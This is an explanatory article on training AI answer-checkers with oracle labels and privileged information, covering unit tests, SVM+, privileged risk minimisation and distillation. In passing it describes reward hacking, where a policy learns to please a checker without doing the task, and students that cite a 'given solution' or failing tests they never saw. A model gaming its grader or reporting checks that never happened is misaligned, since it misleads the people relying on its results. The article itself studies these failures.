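# Training AI checkers on ground truth they will not have in use

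## What a checker sees in training and what it has in use

A checker is a machine-learning model that judges whether a proposed answer is correct. The answer might be a computer program, a solution to a mathematics problem or a paragraph of medical advice. Its output might be a yes or no, a probability, or a written list of faults. Papers also call checkers verifiers, judges or critics, not always consistently. Developers of large language models use checkers' scores to train another model and, after training, to choose which of several answers a user gets.

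A checker needs training examples that are labeled right or wrong. People can label them, but that is slow and costs money. It is cheaper to use an oracle, which is a source of ground truth such as a set of unit tests, an answer key, a calculator or a proof checker. Oracles exist for only some kinds of work, so developers train a checker where they have an oracle and then use it where they have none, hoping the skill carries over.

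The contrast between work with an oracle and work without one is unusually sharp in late 2026. In early December OpenAI published six papers, written by an internal AI model, which argue that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, is false. One line of argument comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language whose core program accepts a proof only if every step follows. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the central theorem that a counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Lean did not check the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and specialists have only begun to examine it. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, welcomes a second proof that builds on Morrison's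 own earlier research, but says it may be "nonsense" because it has no Lean version yet.

Most tasks people give AI have no check comparable to Lean. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks the available checks in eight levels. Proof assistants such as Lean are at the top, followed by executable tests, then physical experiments or simulators. A model's opinion of its own output is at the bottom. Most kinds of AI research agent in the survey rely heavily on the lower levels, and the checks available for everyday advice or essay writing are unlikely to rank any higher.

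### One function and its hidden tests

Suppose a language model has to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. It writes a function whose body is the single line `return sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element. For [3, 1, 2], the function correctly returns 2. For [5, 5, 1], it returns 5, but the correct answer is 1 because the two fives are the same number.

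The model that wrote the function is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever produces the answers. The developer also has a file of unit tests, each of which runs the function on one input and compares the result with the expected one. These tests are called hidden because the policy is never given them. The function passes the test with [3, 1, 2] but fails the one with [5, 5, 1], so it fails overall. The tests are the oracle in this example. The checker is a model that reads the task and the function and predicts the overall result without running any code.

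Each training item is a triple (x, s, o), where x is the task, s is the proposed answer and o is the oracle's output. In use, the checker is a function v(x, s), without o. If a user requests code for which nobody has written tests, v has to catch the problem with the repeated fives from the request and the policy's code alone.

Studies differ in what they withhold from the checker. In one experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model sees the code and the tests, but not the results of running them, and predicts whether each test would pass. This is much easier than computing v(x, s), because a test with the input [5, 5, 1] shows the model where to look for the bug.

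Many oracles also fall short of "ground truth". A test suite covers only a few of a vast number of possible inputs, so a policy can pass it and still be wrong on the rest (*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, 2026). A formal verifier, which proves that a program meets a written specification, covers every input, but somebody has to supply the specification. On three coding benchmarks, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* that between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark and the policy.

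A failed test is firmer evidence if the test is right, but developers increasingly have models write the tests, and those tests can be wrong. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), junior coding experts reviewed such tests and found only 21% both correct and complete. Of the programs that failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests that the experts wrote themselves. So o can be wrong whether a program passes or fails, and a checker that learns to predict o can also learn its mistakes.

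### A verdict, or an explanation

If the developer keeps only the oracle's pass or fail, training the checker is ordinary supervised learning, with the pair (x, s) as the input and o as its label. A spam filter is trained the same way, on emails that people have marked. The oracle's absence in use is then normal, because every supervised learner is trained so that it can work without labels afterwards.

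Besides a verdict, running the tests shows the developer which test failed, on what input, and that the function returned 5 instead of 1. A list with a single element produces an error message because it has no second-to-last element. The developer may also have a reference solution, here `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which removes duplicates before sorting.

In the strict sense, privileged information is information about an example, beyond its label, that a model receives in training but not in use. A broader definition that included the label, which for a checker is the correct verdict, would cover all supervised learning. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) contrasts an ordinary learner, which gets pairs (x, y) of an example and its label, with one that gets triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is the privileged information.

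One of their examples is a biopsy. The image is x, the diagnosis of cancer or no cancer is y, and the pathologist's written report is x*. The finished rule has to work from the image alone, because a surgeon in mid-operation cannot wait for the pathologist. For the Python function, x is the task and the code together, y is pass or fail, and x* is the failing test, the error message or the reference solution. The classical theory is about how much a good x* can reduce the number of training examples needed.

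Recent work on language models mostly gives x* to a teacher or a grader. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews a method that uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student answers from the question alone. The teacher also sees the reference solution, or feedback from running the code, and uses it to compute the probability of each token (word fragment) the student could have written at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which is a form of distillation.

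In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the teacher the feedback a coding website would show a user, such as a division-by-zero error with the line number and the last input. A teacher that reads "expected 1, got 5" should assign `sorted(xs)` a lower probability than before and leave the probabilities of most of the remaining code unchanged. A pass or fail result doesn't show which part of the code is wrong.

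*Gained In Translation* (Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to reason in 18 languages, including Swahili, with a language model as judge. The judge may be weak in Swahili, but it has a reference solution in English and only has to pick which of two Swahili answers agrees better with it. The policy never receives the reference.

All three of these works use privileged information to train a policy, and a checker may not benefit in the same way. The method is easy to adapt, though. A teacher judges the function with the failing test in view, and the checker is trained to reach the same judgement without it. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students whose teachers had seen the solution began to write about "the given solution" when they had only the question. A checker trained this way would probably pick up a similar habit and cite failing tests that nobody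 ran.

### How checkers work, and how to score them

One verdict per answer is enough for a one-line function. For a long mathematical argument, developers often want a process reward model, a checker that scores each step, so that an error in line three lowers the score for line three. A critic goes further and writes out what is wrong ("returns 5 for [5, 5, 1]"). The writing can be part of the checking, because *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites research which found that locating an error can require explicit written reasoning.

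The simplest use of a checker is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N functions and the developer keeps the one the checker rates highest. The policy doesn't change, and if all N functions are wrong, the checker cannot help.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy writes several answers to each question, an oracle scores each one (often just 1 or 0), and an update to the policy makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Where no oracle exists, a checker can supply the score. The policy may then learn to score well with the checker without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking.

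The same procedure can train a checker. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) shows a model a programming problem and two to five candidate programs, exactly one of which passes all the tests. The model reasons in writing, picks a candidate, and earns a reward of 1 if the choice is correct. The tests are used only to label the correct program, so the checker never learns which tests a wrong program failed.

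Plain accuracy is a poor way to score a checker. If 90 out of 100 functions are correct, a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. Balanced accuracy averages the checker's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect items. The checker that accepts everything gets 100% on the correct items and 0% on the incorrect ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

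Xu and colleagues had two language models look for errors in the models' own solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. When a model reported an error, it was right about 96% of the time, but the models flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong solutions. The published figures imply that they accepted more than 99% of the correct ones, which puts their balanced accuracy at roughly 55%.

Even a balanced figure is an average, so it can hide clusters of errors. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, with other language models as judges. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, but its overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss.

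### Three ways to lose the oracle

"It works without the oracle" can describe three quite different situations, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another.

In the mildest case, the developer withholds only the oracle. The checker judges the same kind of short programs as in training, but on new problems and with no tests to run. The main experiment in *Aletheia* covers this case. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained checkers on 50,000 lists of programs, then tried them on lists from new problems. The largest checker, with 14 billion parameters, picked the correct program 88% of the time, compared with 32% for guessing. When the programs came from stronger models than any whose code it had trained on, it picked correctly 84% of the time.

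The tasks may also get harder or less formal in use. Most of the wrong programs in those training lists passed at most half of their tests. When the researchers substituted wrong programs that passed 70% to 90%, the same checker's score fell to 67%. The function that fails on repeated fives is one such near miss, and near misses matter because a competent policy makes few crude mistakes.

A separate difficulty is that a checker may have to judge work that is less formal than what it was trained on. For example, a checker trained on Lean proofs may have to judge proofs in ordinary English, which Lean cannot check. Researchers can still measure how often the checker is right if they pay experts to judge the same proofs.

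The last possibility is a domain that never had an oracle. Ding and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that designs clinical trials. The outcome of the trial would settle whether a design is good, but nobody has run the trial. A reviewer can only confirm that the cited evidence exists and that the reasoning has no obvious hole. A checker for such work has no oracle-labelled examples from the domain to learn from.

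In use, the checker also has no ground truth to be scored against, which may be the worse problem. Researchers use a stand-in instead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and scores other judges by how often they agree with it. The experiment is well controlled, but it measures how closely one model imitates another, and it counts the large model's mistakes as correct answers. With programs, the best *Aletheia* checker scored 21 points lower on near misses than on crude errors, and the researchers could measure the drop because they could still run the tests. No one can compute a comparable figure for a trial design until the trial has been run.

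## Learning from information available only in training: the classical theory

Vladimir Vapnik, who helped invent the support vector machine, described training-only information in the afterword to a 2006 edition of one of his books, where he called it "hidden" information. *A New Learning Paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) renamed it "privileged" information and introduced the triples (x, x*, y), where x* is available in training but not in use. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012) retells one of that paper's medical examples, in which x is a patient's symptoms today, x* is how the symptoms develop over the next three months, and y is the outcome of treatment after a year.

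A rule that never receives x* can still benefit from it, because x* can show which training examples are hard. The classical theory develops this idea for the support vector machine (SVM), which is much simpler than a neural network. Few developers would use an SVM to check programs today, but it expresses the difficulty of each example as a single number, which makes it possible to prove results about difficulty.

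### Slack, and how SVM+ predicts it

An SVM represents each example as a list of numbers x, computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, and uses the sign of the score as its verdict. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b. For a checker, the numbers would describe the task and the program, and the label y would be +1 for a program that passes its tests and −1 for one that fails. The product y·f(x) is positive when the verdict is correct, and training tries to make it at least 1 on every example. An example's slack is the amount by which this product falls short of 1.

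Take three answers to the earlier task of returning the second-largest distinct number in a list, with invented scores:

| Program returns | y | f(x) | y·f(x) | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| `xs` | −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 1.7 |

The checker easily rejects the second program, which returns the whole list. It wrongly accepts the third, the near miss that fails on repeated numbers. Any slack above 1 means a wrong verdict.

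Real data nearly always contain examples like the third, so the usual SVM allows slack at a price. With ξ_i as the slack of example i, it solves this problem:

```
minimize     ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i
subject to   y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i   and   ξ_i ≥ 0,   for every i
```

The first term keeps the weights small, which keeps the gap between the two classes wide. C is the penalty for each unit of slack. The SVM can give each example as much slack as necessary, independently of the others.

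SVM+ removes that freedom. It computes the slack of every example from x*, using one linear rule with weights w* and offset d. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, write it as follows:

```
minimize     ½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (w*·x*_i + d)
subject to   y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·x*_i + d)
and          w*·x*_i + d ≥ 0,   for every i
```

SVM+ replaces each slack ξ_i with w*·x*_i + d, and γ sets how strongly training favors a simple slack rule. Training fits the slack rule and the decision rule together. The developer then discards w* and d, and the finished checker computes w·x + b from the task and the code.

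A failing test's output is a natural x* here because it can show how hard a program is to judge from its code. Almost any checker should be able to reject a program that crashes on its first line, but one that fails only on the input [5, 5, 1], with "Expected 1, got 5", is hard to judge. To keep the arithmetic simple, let x* be the share of tests that a failing program passed, or 0 if the program passed them all. Suppose `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes 85% of the tests and `xs` passes none. With w* = 2 and d = 0, the predicted slacks are 1.7 for `sorted(xs)[-2]` and 0 for the other two programs, as in the table.

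The best checker in *Aletheia* did much worse against wrong programs that passed most of their tests, which is some evidence that the share of tests passed tracks difficulty.

However, this x* has the same value for all correct programs, so it cannot be used to mark one as harder to recognize than another. If a correct program is written in an unusual style and needs slack, SVM+ can provide it only by raising d, which gives every other program the same extra slack, all of it penalized at weight C.

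### Why knowing the slack could save examples

The theory measures learning by the error gap, which is the error rate of the learned rule minus that of the best rule the learner could have chosen. How fast this gap shrinks as the number of training examples n grows depends on whether the best rule makes any errors.

If one of the candidate rules is always right, a single mistake is enough to eliminate a candidate. A candidate that is wrong 1% of the time makes a mistake about once in 100 examples, so the learner can eliminate it after a few hundred.

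Now suppose the best rule is wrong 25% of the time. One mistake is then not enough to reject a rule, and the learner has to count mistakes to tell a 25% error rate from a 26% one. An error rate measured on n examples fluctuates by roughly 1/√n, so detecting a difference of one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 examples.

Knowing the slacks turns the second problem into the first. Pechyony and Vapnik imagine an oracle that gives the learner the best rule's loss on each training example. This oracle is much stronger than a test suite, which supplies only y. With the oracle's losses, the learner rejects any rule whose loss is higher than the best rule's on even one example. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this eliminates every rule that makes a mistake where the best rule does not. The error gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n in the worst case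 without the oracle.

Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 examples at a rate of 1/√n and 100 at a rate of 1/n. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) uses the same numbers. Vapnik and Izmailov use 100,000 and 320, which correspond to a gap of about 0.003.

The constants in both bounds are sizable because they depend on the VC dimension h of the class of rules, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the two bounds scale as √(h/n) and h/n. If h is 50, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 500,000 examples at the slow rate and 5,000 at the fast one. The ratio is still 100, but training a checker on only 100 programs is unlikely to be enough.

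Vapnik and Izmailov also explain the difference by counting unknowns. If each example consists of k numbers, the SVM's rule has k + 1 unknowns. Training must also estimate one slack for each of the n examples, so there are always more unknowns than examples. If an oracle supplies the slacks, only k + 1 unknowns remain. They call this explanation a guess, but the 1/n rate with known slacks is a theorem, which they credit to Vapnik and Vashist.

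### What a real teacher has to supply

Nobody knows the slacks of the best rule in advance, because finding that rule is the purpose of training. A real teacher, whether a pathologist or a test suite, can only supply extra information x*, and the learner has to estimate the slacks from it. The learner therefore has to learn both the decision rule and a rule that predicts the slacks, and it may learn the second more slowly.

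A second theorem of Vapnik and Vashist, which Vapnik and Izmailov restate, bounds the error rate of the learned rule by the sum of two terms. The first is of order (h + h*)/n, where h* is the VC dimension of the class of slack rules, and shrinks quickly. The second is the probability that the learned slack rule permits a mistake. The learner must estimate the slack rule from the same n examples, and in standard situations this probability approaches its best value only at the slow rate of √(h*/n).

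The improvement depends on two assumptions. The first is that the class of slack rules is small. If h is 1,000 and h* is 10, then, ignoring constants again, the ordinary slow rate requires 10 million examples for a gap of 0.01, while the two terms together require about 260,000, even though the slack rule itself improves slowly. The second assumption is that the teacher chose x* so well that the slack rule can be learned faster than 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov do not prove that such teachers exist, but they "guess" that a really intelligent one can manage it.

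They give a reason to expect h* to be small. Pixels can depict anything, so a rule that reads biopsy images has to come from a large class. A much smaller class is enough for rules that use the pathologist's vocabulary, because it describes only cancer. Program text is like the pixels in this respect, while a list of twenty kinds of test failure is closer to the pathologist's vocabulary.

Vapnik and Izmailov also use the narrow vocabulary for what they call knowledge transfer. The learner finds a rule that predicts y from x*, breaks it into a few parts, and learns to estimate each part from x. A checker built this way might use a program's code to estimate separately whether it fails on repeated values and whether it fails on very short lists, then combine the estimates into a verdict. Each estimate may be easier to learn than the verdict.

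The argument assumes that the teacher produces x* by looking at x, so x* adds no information about the label beyond what x already contains. Test results fit this assumption unusually well, because the same program normally gives the same output on the same input. The medical example fits it badly, because today's symptoms do not determine what happens over the next three months.

### Privileged empirical risk minimization

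Empirical risk minimization chooses the rule with the lowest loss on the training data. Pechyony and Vapnik define a privileged version that works with many kinds of loss and is not limited to SVMs. It chooses a decision rule, which takes x as input, and a correcting rule, which takes x*. It minimizes the correcting rule's loss, subject to the condition that the decision rule's loss is no larger than the correcting rule's on any training example. The version they analyze replaces this condition with a penalty for violating it.

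They prove that the decision rule's error gap shrinks as 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, under strong assumptions. The main one is that some correcting rule has exactly the same loss as the best decision rule on every example that can occur. If none does, the method may still converge quickly, but to an error that can be higher than the best decision rule's. The proof also requires a technical condition that rules out violations of the constraint that carry little penalty, and the two classes of rules together must be easy to learn from.

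Under the main assumption, an x* that simply reveals the label is no use for training a checker. For example, "there is an error message, so the program failed" is a perfect correcting rule, with no loss on any program. No decision rule that sees only the code can match it, so the assumption excludes such an x*. A useful x* lets the learner predict where the best code-only checker will go wrong.

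Pechyony and Vapnik illustrate the gain with an artificial problem in which x has only four possible values. The best decision rule is wrong with probability ¼ − 2ε, and a very different rule is wrong with probability ¼ + ε. If ε is 0.001, the two error rates are 24.8% and 25.1%, and ordinary training learns at the slow rate until it has about 56,000 examples.

The teacher in the example picks an x* that makes the two rules easier to distinguish. The best correcting rule compatible with the good decision rule is wrong 24.8% of the time, while the best one compatible with the rival is wrong 50% of the time. The learner can therefore reject the rival early, and by Pechyony and Vapnik's calculation the fast rate starts at 12 examples. The example proves that privileged information can help a great deal, though in a problem they designed for the purpose. They leave the corresponding proof for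 SVM+ to future work.

The general proof also contains a mistake. Pechyony and Vapnik add the VC dimensions of the two classes of rules to get the dimension of the combined problem. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, construct two classes on three points, each of dimension 1, whose combination has dimension 3. Their corrected upper limit is about 13.8(h + h* + 1) when every loss is 0 or 1. The dimension still grows in proportion to h + h*, so the mistake does not refute the 1/n rate, but the figure of 12 examples was calculated from the incorrect sum.

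Their larger result is about how rich x* can be. In the case they study, the correcting rule marks training examples that the learner should ignore, perhaps because the label looks unreliable. An ignored example counts as much as a mistake. The total of ignored examples and remaining mistakes therefore can't be lower than the number of mistakes ordinary training would have made, so any advantage has to come from faster convergence.

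Sharoni and Sabato show that for large classes or large samples, the guarantee for the privileged method can be better than the ordinary one only if h* is at most about 2.25 times h. Their condition for improvement cannot hold if some decision rule fits all the training data, which makes sense because there is then no slack to explain.

This limit is awkward for checkers because the most obvious privileged information, a full record of a program's execution, can be far longer than the program. A model that reads the record may need more capacity than one that reads the code. A developer could keep h* small by reducing the record to a few categories of failure, but that would lose detail.

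Still, the result compares worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't show that a rich x* does harm in a particular problem, and Sharoni and Sabato limit it to this one method. They also suggest that x* might help with computation. Practical training usually minimizes a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, and a few outliers can distort that substitute badly. If x* identifies the outliers, training can exclude them.

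### Weights can do everything SVM+ does

In a plain SVM, the penalty C also sets a limit, the same for all examples, on how much any one example can influence the finished rule. In SVM+, x* raises the limit for some examples and lowers it for others, and the changes add up to zero.

*Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM* (Lapin, Hein and Schiele, 2014) uses this to prove that a weighted SVM can always replicate an SVM+ solution. A weighted SVM does not use x*, but it gives each training example its own penalty for slack. The developer can get suitable penalties from the SVM+ solution. So in SVM+, privileged information is one way to choose weights for the training examples, and a developer who can choose good weights by other means does not need it.

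SVM+ cannot reproduce every weighted SVM solution. Lapin, Hein and Schiele show that, under the weights corresponding to an SVM+ solution, the weighted average slack is always at least as large as the plain average. This is because the sum of each example's change in weight times its predicted slack equals γ‖w*‖², which cannot be negative. SVM+ therefore cannot, on balance, shift weight from high-slack examples to low-slack ones.

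Their counterexample has three points on a line, at 1, 2 and 3, with labels +1, −1 and +1 and weights 4, 6 and 2. No single threshold can classify all three correctly. The weighted SVM misclassifies the point at 3, which has the lowest weight, and finds f(x) = −2x + 3, which puts the boundary at 1.5. The first two points have no slack. The point at 3 scores −3 but would need at least +1 to have no slack, so its slack is 4.

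The unweighted average slack is 4/3. The weighted average is only (2 × 4)/12, or 2/3, which violates the inequality. No choice of x*, C or γ will make SVM+ return this rule. When Lapin, Hein and Schiele built x* from the slacks, SVM+ returned a rule with the opposite predictions.

The theorem shows that SVM+ gives more weight to hard examples than to easy ones, although Sharmanska and colleagues describe it as concentrating on easy examples and playing down hard ones. Their own alternative, Margin Transfer, fits that description better. It first trains an SVM on x* and measures how clearly that SVM classifies each example. The rule that uses x then only has to match this margin, or a small minimum if the margin is lower, so an example that was classified badly even with x* has little influence.

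Which behavior is better depends on why an example is hard. Near misses are hard but correctly labeled, and training should probably give them more weight if the checker has to catch them. Mislabeled programs, such as correct ones that fail a faulty model-written test, are also hard. A good checker would accept these correct programs, but each acceptance would be labeled a mistake, so the slack would be large. A developer would want to give such examples very little weight. SVM+ can do that for a few of them, but not for high-slack examples in general.

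### Random features, and a new use in 2026

SVM+ should gain nothing from x* if x* has no connection to the task. *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+* (Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla, 2014) used randomly generated features as x*. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the results were identical to those of a plain SVM. The 2024 paper's own criticism also covers newer methods.

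The SVM+ problem shows one way this can happen. With enough random numbers per example, a linear rule can assign any slack to any example, and when γ is close to zero, doing so adds almost no penalty. SVM+ then reduces to a plain SVM. This result alone is reassuring, because it means the useless information did no harm. It becomes a criticism wherever genuine x* does no better than random numbers, which an experiment can rule out only by comparing the two.

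None of the classical results shows how to construct a good x*. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (Ding and Akoglu, 2026) proposes a way to do so for tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on a very large number of artificial tables. Given a new table in which some rows have labels, such a network predicts the labels of other rows without further training. Ding and Akoglu's network is for detecting outliers.

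A computer program generates each artificial table, so the developer knows exactly how the data arose, for example from three clusters with certain centers and spreads. Developers normally discard this knowledge, but Ding and Akoglu encode it and give it to the network as x*. A second part of the network learns to reconstruct the encoding from the table alone, and the reconstruction gradually replaces the original during training. In use, the network has only the reconstruction. Ding and Akoglu also supply summary statistics such as averages and quantiles, but these are not privileged in the strict sense because anyone can compute them for a new table.

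On artificial tables, the network learned faster than one trained without x* and ended with a lower loss. The evidence from 57 real datasets is weaker. The network's results after 650 rounds of training did not differ significantly from the ordinary network's after 920, and the same was true of 700 rounds compared with 1,050. This suggests that using x* reduces the training needed by about 30%. It does not show that the final model is better, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the results were equal.

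Ding and Akoglu also state two theorems in which privileged information lowers the best achievable error, but these are harder to accept. Both assume that for every privileged model at least as good overall as the best ordinary one, some ordinary model does at least as well on every case. Such a privileged model can then only equal the best ordinary model on average, which seems to contradict the conclusion that its error is strictly lower. The experiments are better evidence for the method.

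A developer could use the same method to train a checker by planting known bugs in correct programs. The record of each planted bug would serve as x*, and it would be more precise than any test message.

### The same distribution in training and in use

All of these rates apply to one fixed distribution. Vapnik and Izmailov assume that the training triples come independently from an unknown distribution, and they measure the finished rule's error on new examples from the same distribution. Pechyony and Vapnik do the same, and so do Sharoni and Sabato.

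For a checker, this roughly means that users bring the same mix of tasks as in training and that the same policy writes the programs. The theory then covers the mildest way of losing the oracle, where the tests are gone and nothing else has changed. It does not cover a switch to a stronger policy, because that policy writes more near misses and fewer crude errors.

A change of task can do more damage. Suppose every training task asks for distinct values, and the checker learns to reject any program that sorts a list without removing duplicates. If users then ask for the second-largest element with repeats counted, the checker will reject `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which is now correct. More training triples from the old tasks would bring the checker closer to the best rule for those tasks, but the bounds contain no term for the new ones.

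x* cannot make up the difference either. Test messages identify hard programs only where there are tests, and the developer discards the slack rule before the checker is in use. The gap of 0.01 that might have been reached with 100 or 10,000 programs applies only to judging programs, so it does not carry over if the same checker has to judge the design of a clinical trial.

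## Learning from a teacher that sees the answer

SVM+ uses privileged information only to estimate how hard each training example is. A more direct approach is to give the information to a teacher model and train the checker, as the student, to copy the teacher's judgements. The approach works with neural networks as well as SVMs, and much of the recent research on privileged information for language models uses it.

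### Generalized distillation

Engineers first used distillation to replace a large, slow model with a small one that gives similar answers. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined it with Vapnik's triples (x, x*, y) and called the result generalized distillation. The developer first trains a teacher to predict y from x*. The teacher then gives every training example a soft label s, which is a probability for each possible verdict. Finally, the developer trains the student, which receives only x, to predict a mixture of the true labels and the soft ones. The student minimizes the average of this loss over the training examples:

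```
(1 − λ) · ℓ( y_i , σ(f_s(x_i)) )  +  λ · ℓ( s_i , σ(f_s(x_i)) )

with   s_i = σ( f_t(x*_i) / T )
```

Here f_t and f_s are the scores that the teacher and the student compute for each verdict, and σ converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy ℓ is large when the student gives a low probability to the verdict that is most probable under the label. The imitation weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the student learns only from the true labels, and at 1 it learns only from the teacher.

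The temperature T controls how extreme the soft labels are. Suppose the teacher's score for "fail" exceeds its score for "pass" by 4 on one program and by 8 on another. At T = 1 the soft labels for "fail" are 98.2% and 99.97%, which are almost the same. At T = 4 they are 73% and 88%, so the student can learn that the second program is the clearer failure.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect a student trained on soft labels to learn faster than the usual 1/√n rate, because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. They do not prove this, and Provodin and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that is hard to satisfy in general. As in the classical theory, an x* that only reveals the verdict does not help, because the soft labels are then copies of y. For soft labels to help, the teacher has to be less sure about borderline programs than about obvious ones.

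### A gain that fades with more data

The 2015 paper's best evidence for the method comes from artificial data. Each example x is a random point in a 50-dimensional space, which a hidden plane divides in two. The label is the side the point lies on, except that random noise flips some labels near the plane. The privileged information x* is the point's exact distance from the plane. With 200 training examples and λ = T = 1, an ordinary model was 88% accurate on new points and the distilled student was 95% accurate. The teacher, which received x* during testing too, reached 96%.

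Provodin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more data:

| Training examples | Ordinary model | Distilled student | Teacher with x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| 500 | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The noise flips about 4.5% of the labels, so no rule can be much more than 95% accurate. The ordinary model reaches that accuracy without help if it has 2,000 examples.

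The classical theory guarantees only that a student can learn from fewer training examples, not that it will learn a better final rule, so this damages the theory less than it may seem. By that standard, a student that needs 200 examples where others need 2,000 is a success. But needing fewer examples matters most when labels are scarce, and developers who train checkers on unit tests have many labels (*Aletheia* used 50,000 lists of programs). How many examples count as "scarce" depends on how complicated x is. Program text is far more complicated than 50 numbers, so a checker might still benefit at training-set sizes where the artificial student did not.

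Another of the 2015 experiments used images of handwritten digits. The teacher was given the full 28 × 28 pixels and the student was given a blurry 7 × 7 version. With 300 or 500 training images, distillation clearly helped. Provodin and colleagues noticed that the original code stopped training after 50 passes through the data. The distilled student was ahead at that point, but its advantage soon disappeared when they trained all the models for longer. Distillation didn't save computing time either, because the teacher also needed 50 passes of training.

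Provodin and colleagues ran their most informative control on a different method, TRAM, which Collier and colleagues published in 2022. TRAM trains a network with two outputs that share their early layers. Only one output receives x*, and the developer discards it after training. On a small test problem with partly random labels, TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network. It learned just as fast when Provodin and colleagues replaced x* with zeros, so the benefit came from the network's structure. They did not run this control on generalized distillation, so the evidence for that method consists of the results with longer training and larger samples.

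They also tried both methods on four real datasets. In the shopping data, the task is to predict a purchase, and x* records whether the user clicked on a product or put it in the cart. In the heart disease data, x* is social and demographic information such as age and income. In the other two datasets, x* is a subset of the original measurements.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Distilled student | Teacher with x* |
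|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.13 | 62.88 | 73.23 |
| Heart disease | 61.64 | 61.11 | 67.38 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.28 | 90.29 | 91.35 |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.05 | 69.09 | 73.08 |

The lower two rows are accuracies. The upper two measure how well the model ranks cases, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. The teachers' results show that x* was informative, but the students gained nothing from it. TRAM did no better, and on the smoking and drinking data it scored 2.5 points lower than the ordinary model.

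Provodin and colleagues say their findings "do not definitively disprove" that privileged information can transfer. The caveat is justified, because the real datasets are large and their x* contains facts that the student cannot infer. For example, a shopper's click happens after the prediction, so the student cannot learn whether this shopper will click by imitating a teacher that was given the click.

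### The student learns the teacher's average

A short derivation shows how far imitation can go. Suppose several training items look identical to the student, because they have the same x. The teacher also has x* and gives the i-th item a probability q_i of being wrong. The student has to give all of them the same probability p. With λ = 1, its average loss on these items is

```
− q̄ · log p  −  (1 − q̄) · log(1 − p)
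```

where q̄ is the average of the q_i. The individual judgements have dropped out of the formula. The loss is lowest at p = q̄, so a student with unlimited data can still learn only the teacher's average verdict, given what the student sees. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the same for a student that imitates a teacher's actions, and call the difference between teacher and student the imitation gap.

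How useful the average is depends on where the fault lies. Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the policy writes `sum(range(1, n))`. Python's `range` stops before its upper limit, so for n = 3 the function returns 3 instead of 6. A teacher that sees the failed test puts the probability of an error near 100%. The same code for the same task always fails that test, so the average is near 100% too. The student can learn the verdict from the request and the code, and with enough similar examples it can learn to check the upper limits of ranges.

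Suppose 100 customers ask, in the same words, for a function that sorts a list of names, and the policy gives each of them `sorted(names)`. Python puts capital letters before small ones, so "Zoe" comes before "adam". Thirty of the customers need the sort to ignore capitalization. Their hidden tests check for this, but their requests don't mention it. A teacher that sees the tests judges all 100 programs correctly. The student sees only the request and the code, which are identical in all 100 cases, so its best answer is a 30% probability of an error for each.

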